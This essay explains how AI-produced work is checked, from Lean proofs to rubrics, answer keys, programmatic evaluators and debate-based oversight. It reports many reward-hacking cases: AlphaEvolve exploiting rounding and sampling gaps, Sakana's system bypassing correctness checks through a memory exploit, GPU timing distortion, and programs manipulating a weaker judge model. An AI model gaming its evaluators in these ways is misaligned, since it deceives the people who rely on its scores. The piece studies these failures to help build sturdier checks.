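People want an explanation of the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a December 1 talk on it. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's prediction that distilling the proof's ideas will take years. Progress in the first two weeks makes that prediction look a little pessimistic, but the remaining part is the hardest.

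### Whether a supervisor has to understand

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many published theorems start by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and plusbeauxjours, in *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, counts hundreds that no longer need the assumption. In Lean, removing it takes one line:

```lean
theorem result : Q := conditional riemann
```

Here `riemann` is the proof of the hypothesis, and `conditional` is an existing proof that the hypothesis implies some statement Q. A proof of an implication is a function, so applying `conditional` to `riemann` gives a proof of Q. For example, Q could be a bound on the error of li(x), a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x. If the hypothesis is true, the error is less than √x · ln x / (8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. When x is a million, the bound is about 550 and the actual error is 130. Anyone can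 now rely on this bound for numbers far too large to check by counting, even if they don't understand the proof of the hypothesis.

Cohn thinks that using answers in this way soon runs into trouble, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Someone from outside mathematics who poses a mathematical question will probably not pose the most useful one, and an answer without an explanation won't show them how to improve the question. Cohn calls an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the "most classical and compelling" of its challenges. But according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), formal verification alone doesn't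 meet the prize rules. Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must gain broad acceptance.

There are signs that problems solved by AI attract less further work. Tao, as summarized by Chuma and colleagues, describes people who obtain a result by prompting a model and then can't answer questions about it or give talks. He says that fewer seminars and collaborations follow, and fewer newcomers join the field. This is one well-placed mathematician's impression after a few months, and it may partly reflect how badly current models write. Cohn says they are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. If models get better at explaining, follow-up work may recover, but supervisors would then have to judge explanations that no kernel has checked.

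For oversight, Cohn's argument bears most directly on Miranda's rule that the verifier checks the answer and people check the question. Someone who wants a faster compression program can decide what to ask for next by using the program and noticing its faults, without reading the proof. In research, though, the next good question often depends on why the last theorem was true. This applies to researchers who use AI to develop a theory of safe AI. If they can't follow the results, they will be tempted to let the AI choose the questions too, which Bob rejects as dangerous in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

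## How checking weakens between formal proof and open-ended judgment

Many tasks, such as choosing the next research question, have no equivalent of Lean's kernel to check the work. Other kinds of work fall between these tasks and a Lean proof, because people can check them only partly or slowly. The table lists seven kinds of work, roughly from the strongest check to the weakest. The last column matters most for oversight, because a check that catches honest mistakes may fail against a system that shapes its answers to pass.

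| Kind of work | Example | Cost and delay of a check | Wrong answers accepted | Does the check survive optimization against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A theorem in Lean | Usually seconds to minutes of computing | None if the checker is sound | Yes, unless the prover finds a flaw in the checker |
| Software proved against a specification | The zlib compression theorem | The same, plus reading the specification | None for the stated property, unknown for the rest | Only for the stated property |
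| Question with a known final answer | A physics calculation | Seconds, once an expert has spent hours or days on the answer | Few if the answer is hard to guess | Mostly, if the system can't see the key |
| Tests and scores | A program run on sample inputs | Seconds to hours | Depends on the tests | Often not |
| Laboratory experiment | Whether a compound kills a bacterium | Days to months | About 5% of useless compounds, at the usual statistical threshold | Partly |
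| Expert review | A conference paper | Hours or days of an expert's time, often over months | Unknown | Poorly |
| Open-ended judgment | A strategy for governing AI | Days of argument, perhaps with no end | Nobody can measure it | Probably not |

A slower check can be more reliable than a faster one. Software tests take seconds, but a program can pass them by recognizing the test inputs. An experiment to see whether a compound kills bacteria takes far longer, but a persuasive argument can't change the result. Experimenters can still fool themselves by running many experiments. If they try 20 useless compounds, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

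### When most proposed answers are wrong

A low false acceptance rate can be misleading. Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 answers to hard problems and 100 are right. A checker that passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. In general, if a share p of the answers is right and the false acceptance rate is f, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

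(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Proposed answers that are right | Accepted answers that are wrong, if f is 1% | The same, if f is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The same checker's approval becomes less trustworthy as problems get harder, because fewer of the proposed answers are right. A checker that looks excellent on school exercises may be nearly useless on open problems. A more capable AI reduces this problem by getting more answers right, but only if it is trying to answer correctly.

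### Picking the best of many attempts

Developers often have a model generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. This favors any wrong answer that the checker overrates. Suppose 1% of attempts are right and score 90, 0.1% are wrong but score 100, and the rest are wrong and score 50. If the attempts are independent, the highest-scoring answer is right about 57% of the time with 100 attempts, but only about 37% of the time with 1,000.

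| Attempts | Chance that the top-scoring answer is right | Chance with a sound checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 57% | 63% |
| 250 | 72% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | over 99.9% |

Picking the highest-scoring answer helps at first, because right answers are ten times as common as overrated ones. But several hundred attempts usually include at least one overrated answer, and it gets picked because overrated answers always score higher than right ones.

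Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, found this rise and fall in an experiment with tiny programs built from six operations, such as adding 1 or squaring. The sound checker ran each program on eight inputs and counted the correct outputs. The weak checker was a simple statistical model that judged a program by its length and which operations it contained, without running it. With one attempt, the program got 8% of outputs right. When the sound checker chose from 2,048 attempts, the chosen program got 83% right. With the weak checker, results peaked at around 512 attempts and fell to 10% by 2,048. In a much larger collection of programs, the weak checker's results levelled off instead of falling.

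Random error in a checker makes it less effective at picking the best of many attempts, even when the error contains nothing to exploit. In Reddy and Karmakar's mathematical model, scores and true quality follow bell curves. The gain in quality from picking the top-scoring attempt with a weak checker equals the gain with a sound checker multiplied by the correlation between the weak checker's scores and true quality. At a correlation of 0.5, a developer needs about 570 attempts to do as well as the best of 10 under a sound checker.

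They also used language models to judge code. A strong judge was more reliable than a weak one. Telling a model to write programs that would win over the judge did not raise the scores, but choosing the top-scoring program from honest attempts produced large gaps between score and performance. Selecting for high scores can therefore badly mislead a supervisor even when the AI isn't trying to deceive.

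### Two accounts of what makes work easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei compared the effort of checking a task with the effort of doing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but testing whether it is healthy would take years. Preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance makes every later check easy.

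Under Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the check ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. Lean only passes or fails proofs, but Wei thinks developers can work around this by averaging over many problems.

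Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, which are nearly all easy to check. But as Wei says, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular, so this record is weak evidence of how AI does on hard-to-check tasks. The law also describes how easily AI can be trained on a task, not whether its answers can be trusted. A set of tests can have all five properties and still reward cheating, because a score that tracks the quality of ordinary answers may not track the quality of answers a system found by searching for high scores.

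The difficulty of checking also depends on who chooses the case. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether a program written by someone else will stop. Requiring each program to come with a proof that it stops avoids this problem.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it:

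- **Number-go-up** work improves a clear measurement, such as how often a model cheats on tests.
- **Normal science** relies on experiments or mathematics. People have to interpret the results, but they have a good record of reaching agreement.
- **Conceptual research** has neither to fall back on when people need a verdict, so they can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and overall plans for AI safety.

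The skill needed to produce a piece of work doesn't affect its category. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because people could check its mathematics and predictions.

Carlsmith adds that people judge work partly by where it came from. A detective may believe Bob's detailed alibi partly because Bob seems incapable of inventing it, but that reason wouldn't apply to a superintelligence. Carlsmith proposes automating experimental safety research first, then using it to improve oversight of conceptual safety research. Researchers could, for example, plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them.

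A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science depends on conceptual work too. The reader had found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger. Repeating the experiments would confirm both, because the mistake was in an unstated assumption about what one of them measured. Carlsmith replied that once an AI suggests such an explanation, people can test it. The reader answered that people can often verify a flaw an AI points out, but can't verify its report that nothing is missing. I think the reader's argument is stronger when supervisors rely on AI critics. A proof assistant's kernel avoids this problem because it rejects a proof with a missing step.

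Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute share this worry. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that even AI that isn't trying to sabotage safety research could produce convincing but dangerously wrong safety assessments, because human judgment of such work is systematically flawed. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that some checks may be unsafe to carry out. For example, the most direct way to learn whether an AI would seize power is to give it an opportunity to do so.

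### Checking arguments step by step in ordinary language

Some researchers keep the layout of a formal proof but write the steps in ordinary language so that language models can check them. In *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) calls this middle level semi-formal. A kernel always gives the same proof the same verdict, but people and language models may not.

Suppose an argument goes from x² = x to x = 1 by dividing both sides by x. The division assumes that x isn't 0, but x = 0 also solves the equation. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) require each argument to list, before and after every step, what it has established so far. A citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem must justify every change to the list. The assumption that x isn't 0 then has to appear as a new entry, and a judge can see that nothing justifies it.

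Theoria attempted 185 expert-level questions and certified its answers to 105, of which 96 matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4%. The model answering the questions was right on 155 of the 185 before any checking, so accepting every answer would have given a precision of 83.8%. Theoria certified answers to eight of the 30 problems that the model had answered incorrectly, a false acceptance rate of about 27%. (The figure is approximate because Theoria can revise an answer before certifying it.) It also declined to certify answers to 58 problems that the model had answered correctly. If these rates held on problems where only 1% of the model's answers were right, about 98% of the certified answers would be wrong.

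Simply asking a model how confident it was in each answer worked as well. Of the 105 answers each model was most confident in, 97 or 98 were right, depending on the model. But the methods made different mistakes, so combining them helped. Theoria and both models all accepted the same 67 answers, and 65 of those were right.

Theoria's format caught 90 of 95 proofs with planted errors, while a judge reading the whole proof caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, of which Theoria caught 29 out of 32 and the other judge caught 20. Both caught 19 of 20 arithmetic mistakes, since a wrong number is equally visible in either format. Theoria missed 5% of planted errors but 27% of the model's own mistakes. Real mistakes are probably harder to catch because some begin with a misreading of the question, after which every step can be justified.

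In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model divide a proof into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check them separately. One Olympiad solution had shown that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative, but a later step treated this as proof that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second, and the mismatch is easy to see when the two claims are side by side.

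The method is still far from reliable. In 100 research papers whose authors later corrected errors, it missed about 40% of those errors even after eight runs. On 16 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed, a single run with a stronger model found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for a model reading the whole proof. About a quarter of its objections matched no error that the referees had found. Barkallah and colleagues give up the guarantee of a formal proof to cover mathematics that formal libraries can't yet express.

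### Scoring answers against a list of criteria

Medical or legal advice usually can't be laid out as a proof, so developers often score it with a rubric. In the usual method, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, someone lists criteria for each question, a language model judges whether an answer meets them, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For a question about sudden chest pain, a rubric might give five points for advising an emergency call, three for naming possible causes and two for clear language. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns 0.7.

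A model can learn to earn points without supplying the content they are meant to reward. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies "vacuous credit", where the judge gives high marks to empty assurances or generic safety advice. In the chest pain example, an answer might earn three points for stating that every likely cause was considered, without naming one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

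*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Averaging several gradings reduces the noise but not the bias. If the judge scores long answers higher, training can keep raising the score by making answers longer.

*Rubric Dropout* measured this by having a stronger judge grade the same answers, without using its scores in training. The training reward and the stronger judge's scores diverged, which suggests that the models were gaming the rubric. The stronger judge is also a language model, so this comparison would not reveal any bias the two judges share. The paper proposes varying the rubric during training, so that a model gains less from following a fixed template.

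### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key leaves much less room for gaming than a rubric, but people make mistakes when writing answer keys. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from experts who had worked out the answers. They converted nearly all the answers into hard-to-guess numbers so that grading needed little judgment. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and computing tools, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3.

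At first Chandra and colleagues thought Astra had answered several more questions wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and each time Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. They also found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions, and changed the key to allow more than one choice.

Such corrections will become more common as models overtake the people who write the keys. If a key is wrong on 5% of problems and a model on 2%, and their mistakes are independent, the key is wrong in about 70% of their disagreements. A developer who trained the model on that key would penalize it for a right answer in most of those disagreements. Rechecking disagreements helps, but it can't reveal mistakes that the model and the key share.

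A correct number can also come from an invalid derivation, as *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns. Before there is a number to check, a physicist has to choose a question and turn it into a calculation. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are worse at these earlier stages, where they tend to fixate on details that people find uninteresting.

### When only experts can judge

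Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both agent-written papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One author objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success. Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same faults when they repeated one project with a different model. Stronger models have come out since, so the results may understate what agents can do.

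The authors were unusually well-informed graders because they had spent months on the same questions. The grading took so much work that the study covered only two papers. The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but the papers were bad enough that this probably didn't change the verdict.

Ordinary peer review takes fewer resources and is much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. These figures are consistent with each other, because if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25, about half of each committee's choices are papers that the other rejected. A developer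 can exploit this inconsistency by submitting many papers and reporting only the successes. If a bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 bad papers gives an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

The agents also got reviews from AI. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight, although other reviewers were far more critical. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. This may mean that AI can recognize good research before it can produce it, though the rejections alone don't show this, since both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

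## When the checker is a program that scores answers

Expert review is far too slow for a system that makes thousands of attempts at the same problem. AI discovery systems instead use a programmatic evaluator, which scores a proposed answer without requiring a formal proof that the answer is right. Evaluators have helped AI find new mathematics, but they have also given top scores to worthless answers.

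### Proposing, scoring and varying

*AgentDiscover* (2026) divides such a system into three parts. A search algorithm selects some earlier attempts, a language model called the proposer writes a new attempt based on them, and the evaluator scores it. The system stores the result and repeats the cycle. The proposer can be wrong most of the time, since bad attempts get low scores and are rarely selected.

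Google DeepMind (2023) introduced an early system of this kind, FunSearch, and credited it with the first discoveries by a language model on open mathematical problems. FunSearch varied a single Python function of up to about 20 lines and used millions of samples from small language models. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, can vary files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. AlphaEvolve's evaluator can run for hours, whereas FunSearch's had to finish within 20 minutes.

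Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They usually had it write programs that search for an answer, not programs that state one. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, so one call to a language model can lead to millions of cheap trials. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Three of the improvements were:

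| Problem | Earlier best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Most points in a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Largest "sofa" that fits through a three-dimensional corridor with two turns | Volume about 1.77 | Volume at least 1.81 |

Other researchers had guessed that 112 points were possible but hadn't found such an arrangement in many months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after people advised it to look for nearly symmetric arrangements with most points close to the edge.

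Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported that AlphaEvolve helped solve some of Erdős's problems and improved bounds on Ramsey numbers. Open-source versions have followed, and one of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In AgentDiscover, from October 2026, a coding agent decides how to search as well as what to propose. The paper cites a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies in which none was reliably better than a simple baseline. Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of evaluator, by contrast, mattered a great deal.

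### Certificates and stand-ins

Some evaluators check an exact certificate, an object that settles the question by itself. FunSearch's best-known result is an example. It concerns cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in line, in a space where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic wraps around at 3. Three different points are in line exactly when their coordinates in each position add up to a multiple of 3. Any two points therefore determine the third point on their line, and the evaluator only has to confirm that this point is not in the set. Take the four points 00, 01, 10 and 11 in two dimensions:

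| Pair | Third point on the line |
|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 02 |
| 00 and 10 | 20 |
| 00 and 11 | 22 |
| 01 and 10 | 22 |
| 01 and 11 | 21 |
| 10 and 11 | 12 |

None of the points on the right is in the set, so the four points are a cap set. In eight dimensions the previous record was 496 points, and *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) presented a cap set of 512. A computer can check its 130,816 pairs of points in well under a second. If the short checking program is correct, the result is as good as a proof that a cap set of that size exists. As with a Lean proof, the check doesn't depend on who found the points or why.

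Other evaluators measure a stand-in for what people want, such as a program's speed on sample inputs. Suppose that a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and that the evaluator tests it at 101 evenly spaced points: 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Consider

f(x) = (x − 0.501)(x − 0.509)

| x | f(x) | Does the evaluator test it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.000009 | Yes |
| 0.505 | −0.000016 | No |
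| 0.51 | 0.000009 | Yes |

The function is negative only between 0.501 and 0.509. That range lies between two neighbouring test points, so the function passes all 101 tests.

A violation this small could be an accident, but a search rewarded for lower values can produce much larger ones. The function −sin²(100πx) equals zero at every test point and is negative everywhere else. Testing 1,001 points would catch it, but −sin²(1000πx) would pass that test. People who choose functions for ordinary reasons would almost never pick one of these, but a search for high scores can easily find them.

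The two kinds of evaluator can also work together. For the spheres in 11 dimensions, the score during the search was the total overlap between spheres, computed with rounded decimals. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, Georgiev and colleagues could use a mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one, so the final claim doesn't depend on the score that guided the search.

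### Answers that beat the evaluator

On the first problem they tried, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a function that maximized a certain ratio of integrals, which the evaluator estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve kept finding highly irregular functions for which the estimate was badly wrong. These functions scored above 0.411, although earlier work had proved that the true ratio can't exceed that value.

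A later mistake was harder to foresee. The problem was to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a large graph, given the share of pairs of points that have a line between them. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, which the evaluator plotted and joined with straight lines. A smaller area under the lines earned a better score. But the true curve bulges upward in places:

| Share of pairs joined | Smallest possible share of triples that form triangles | Straight line between the first and last rows |
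|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0% | 0% |
| 7/12 | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| 2/3 | 22.2% | 22.2% |

AlphaEvolve placed its graphs so that the straight lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and the computed area was smaller than the true minimum. The researchers noticed because they already knew the exact answer.

Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, describes a third case, a search for polygons in which every corner is the same distance from four others. The evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many corners so close together that the evaluator counted their distances as equal.

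Language models inside the evaluator were also vulnerable. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs could question a cheap model that had been given a hidden function and told not to reveal it. The best programs came to use questions that got the model to reveal the function. Georgiev and colleagues then allowed only yes-or-no replies, which prevented this, but many of the answers were still wrong. In these experiments the search rewarded programs for manipulating a weaker model, which is a serious warning for anyone planning to use a weak model as a judge.

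The best-known commercial case involved programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said wrote GPU programs that ran up to 100 times faster than standard ones (quoted in Import AI, 2025). Outside users tested the results within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown and that Lucas Beyer, an engineer at OpenAI, pointed to a bug in the code. The company then admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let programs avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

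That September, Sakana's researchers published a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard collection, and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times, or 1.49 times without the tasks that had known loopholes. Some programs had gained false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times by methods such as storing the right outputs for particular inputs. KernelBench's developers list further tricks in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. For example, a program that did nothing could pass because the evaluator read its output from memory that still held the correct answer.

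*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes an 18-fold speed-up that was entirely false. A model in training had learned to write programs that moved work into extra GPU queues, which distorted the timing. The researchers found this themselves, but warn that such cases often take careful human inspection to detect.

The problem continued in 2026. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) adds a review step to reject programs that game the test, and applies it to Sakana's archive of about 30,000 programs before comparing results. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 surprising cases from across machine learning, 16 of them new. In one, misleading comments in a program fooled the AI that evaluated it. The collection mostly leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behavior, so these cases generally arose while people were working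 on something else. A collection of anecdotes can't show how often this happens. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* is more systematic, using thousands of runs by three leading models to compare the score an agent could see with its performance on tasks it never saw.

People noticed most of these exploits because the scores were absurd or broke a proven limit. An open problem may have no proven limit close to the best known answer, and a false gain of 5% would attract much less suspicion than one of 10,000%. The documented cases therefore probably overrepresent crude exploits.

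### Making the evaluator harder to fool

Computers usually round decimals to about 16 digits, so a search can exploit the rounding errors. Exact arithmetic avoids this by storing numbers as fractions. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. But exact arithmetic doesn't help if the evaluator tests the wrong points. The function f is positive at 0.50 and 0.51, however precisely a computer calculates it.

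Interval arithmetic covers the gaps between test points by calculating with whole ranges of numbers. For every x from 0.50 to 0.51, x − 0.501 lies between −0.001 and 0.009, and x − 0.509 lies between −0.009 and 0.001, so their product lies between −0.000081 and 0.000009. That range includes negative numbers, so the evaluator would not pass f. The method can also reject good answers. If it treats (x − 0.505)² as a product of two separate ranges, it gets a range from −0.000025 to 0.000025 and would reject the function, although a square is never negative. Dividing the interval into smaller pieces gives tighter ranges but takes more computation.

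Conservative scoring applies the same idea more generally by assuming the worst wherever the true value is uncertain. Georgiev and colleagues repaired the triangle problem by replacing the straight lines with limits they could prove. Given only the first and last rows of the triangle table, the repaired evaluator would put the middle value at 22.2%. That is much too high, but it gives AlphaEvolve no unearned credit, and adding more graphs brings the estimate down toward the true value.

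For the sofa problem, the evaluator counted only the parts of the shape that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement, not just at sampled moments. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, while the researchers' best estimate was 1.84. The lower figure still beat earlier designs, but a smaller real improvement might not have shown up in such a cautious score.

When the answer is a program, no simple calculation covers all inputs, so the usual remedy is hidden tests. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) traces the failures that Lange and colleagues documented to the lack of a requirement that the evaluator try input sizes the system had not seen. Georgiev and colleagues saw the effect of a narrow test when they used AlphaEvolve on a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored its programs only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 36 or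 2,025. One program was optimal on all of those but inconsistent on other sizes.

Hidden tests, like spot checks of a long argument, catch common failures much better than rare ones. They also lose their value if developers keep choosing whichever program does best on them, because the search then optimizes for those tests too. *Kernel Contracts* acknowledges that stricter requirements will not eliminate reward hacking.

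None of these measures works if the program under test can interfere with the evaluator, as Sakana's could. The check on a cap set is easy to protect because the program can be stopped and its list of points checked on another machine. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof did much the same when they exported it as data. Speed measurements are harder to protect this way because the evaluator has to time the untrusted program while it is running.

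The strongest remedy is a formal proof of the final answer. Georgiev and colleagues managed this once, for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They worked in a three-dimensional space whose coordinates wrap around at a prime p. AlphaEvolve found a construction that seemed to work for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for its size:

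p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5 this gives 53 of the 125 points, which anyone can confirm by counting. A third system, AlphaProof, then turned Deep Think's argument into a Lean proof, so the result no longer depended on the primes the evaluator had tried. In four dimensions the argument used mathematics too advanced for AlphaProof, and the researchers had to check it by hand. AI has become far better at writing Lean proofs since then, so this limit now matters less for mathematics. For a GPU program, someone would still have to write a formal statement of what it should compute and a model of how long the chip takes to run it.

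All these remedies take expert labor. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints needed to guide it toward valid solutions. People often notice that they forgot to specify something only when the search finds a solution that takes advantage of the omission.

### Why a good score does not mean the best possible answer

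A single example can prove that something is possible, but proving that nothing better exists requires ruling out every alternative, and a score gives no information about alternatives the search never tried. In the sphere problem, for example, the best arrangement found in each dimension gives a lower limit on the true maximum, but the upper limit comes from a separate proof.

| Dimension | Spheres in the best known arrangement | Proven upper limit |
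|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 240 |
| 9 | 306 | 363 |
| 10 | 510 | 553 |
| 11 | 593 | 868 |

In eight dimensions, the lower and upper limits are equal, so the answer is 240. In 11 dimensions, the answer could still be any number from 593 to 868 after AlphaEvolve's result.

A search that stops improving may still be far from the best answer. One of Erdős's problems asks for a long list of +1s and −1s that stays balanced. For every d, the running total of the entries at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on must never go above 2 or below −2. AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before its progress slowed. With a hint about the structure of good lists, it reached 380 in the same time. Mathematicians already knew that the maximum is 1,160. Without that knowledge, someone might have taken the slowdown at 200 to mean that the search was near the limit.

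A failed search for counterexamples is weak evidence that a conjecture is true. AlphaEvolve found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures. Tao points out that this may be because the conjectures are true, or because AlphaEvolve tried only the obvious constructions, which earlier researchers had probably tested without reporting their failures.

A correct score can mislead people who extrapolate from it to sizes that weren't tested. For one problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better than the best known general construction when the prime involved was around a billion. Georgiev and colleagues examined the method and concluded that the advantage would disappear for much larger primes, so the scores, though correct at the sizes tested, were not evidence of a better general construction.

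For some problems, a certificate can also prove the upper limit. In sphere packing, a function with the right properties proves that no packing can exceed a certain density, and in 8 and 24 dimensions this limit equals the density of the best known packing. A program can search for such functions the same way it searches for packings. Georgiev and colleagues tried this with AlphaEvolve and got competitive limits, but no new records. They had to check the functions using exact fractions and extra digits, because a small rounding error could make a function appear to prove a false limit.

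## What oversight experiments with mathematics problems have found

A computer can confirm a cap set by exact calculation, but most mathematical arguments are in ordinary language, and someone has to decide whether to believe them. Researchers have tested several ways of helping a weak judge do this, mostly on problems whose answers they already know. In recent experiments, having one AI criticize another's answer has often helped, but how much depended heavily on the judge, the alternative it was compared with and the kind of question.

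### Experiments from 2024

A model trained only to reach right answers may write solutions that are hard to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to prevent this with a game based on grade-school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards in one role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in another for incorrect solutions that fooled it. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated. The solutions became easier to check, even for people with little time, but the prover was less accurate than one trained only to get answers right.

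Researchers now call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other learns to translate the finished solution into a form that is easier to check. Training changes only the translator, so the solver keeps its accuracy. The translator is rewarded for faithful translation because repairing mistakes, as ChatGPT did with the bad proof about x³ − x² − x + 1, would hide them from the judge. The paper reports clearer solutions without any loss of accuracy, but leaves careful measurement with human readers to later work.

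*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with two simpler arrangements on mathematics, programming, logic and other tasks. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In direct question-answering, the judge answers without help. When the consultant was randomly assigned a right or wrong answer to defend, judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. But on mathematics and other tasks where the judge could see all the relevant information, debate had no consistent advantage over the judge working alone. The judge working alone is the harder baseline to beat, because a consultant who must defend wrong answers half the time is a poor adviser. Later studies have mostly let the consultant choose which answer to defend.

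Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether human supervision on easy problems could help a model with hard ones. Using MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, they trained a scoring model on human labels for levels 1 to 3, then used it to score solutions at levels 4 and 5. On a standard set of 500 MATH problems, a model with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% by submitting the highest-scoring of 1,024 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the scores reached 34.0%. MATH soon became too easy for such experiments. OpenAI's o1 could solve almost all of it by December 2024, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

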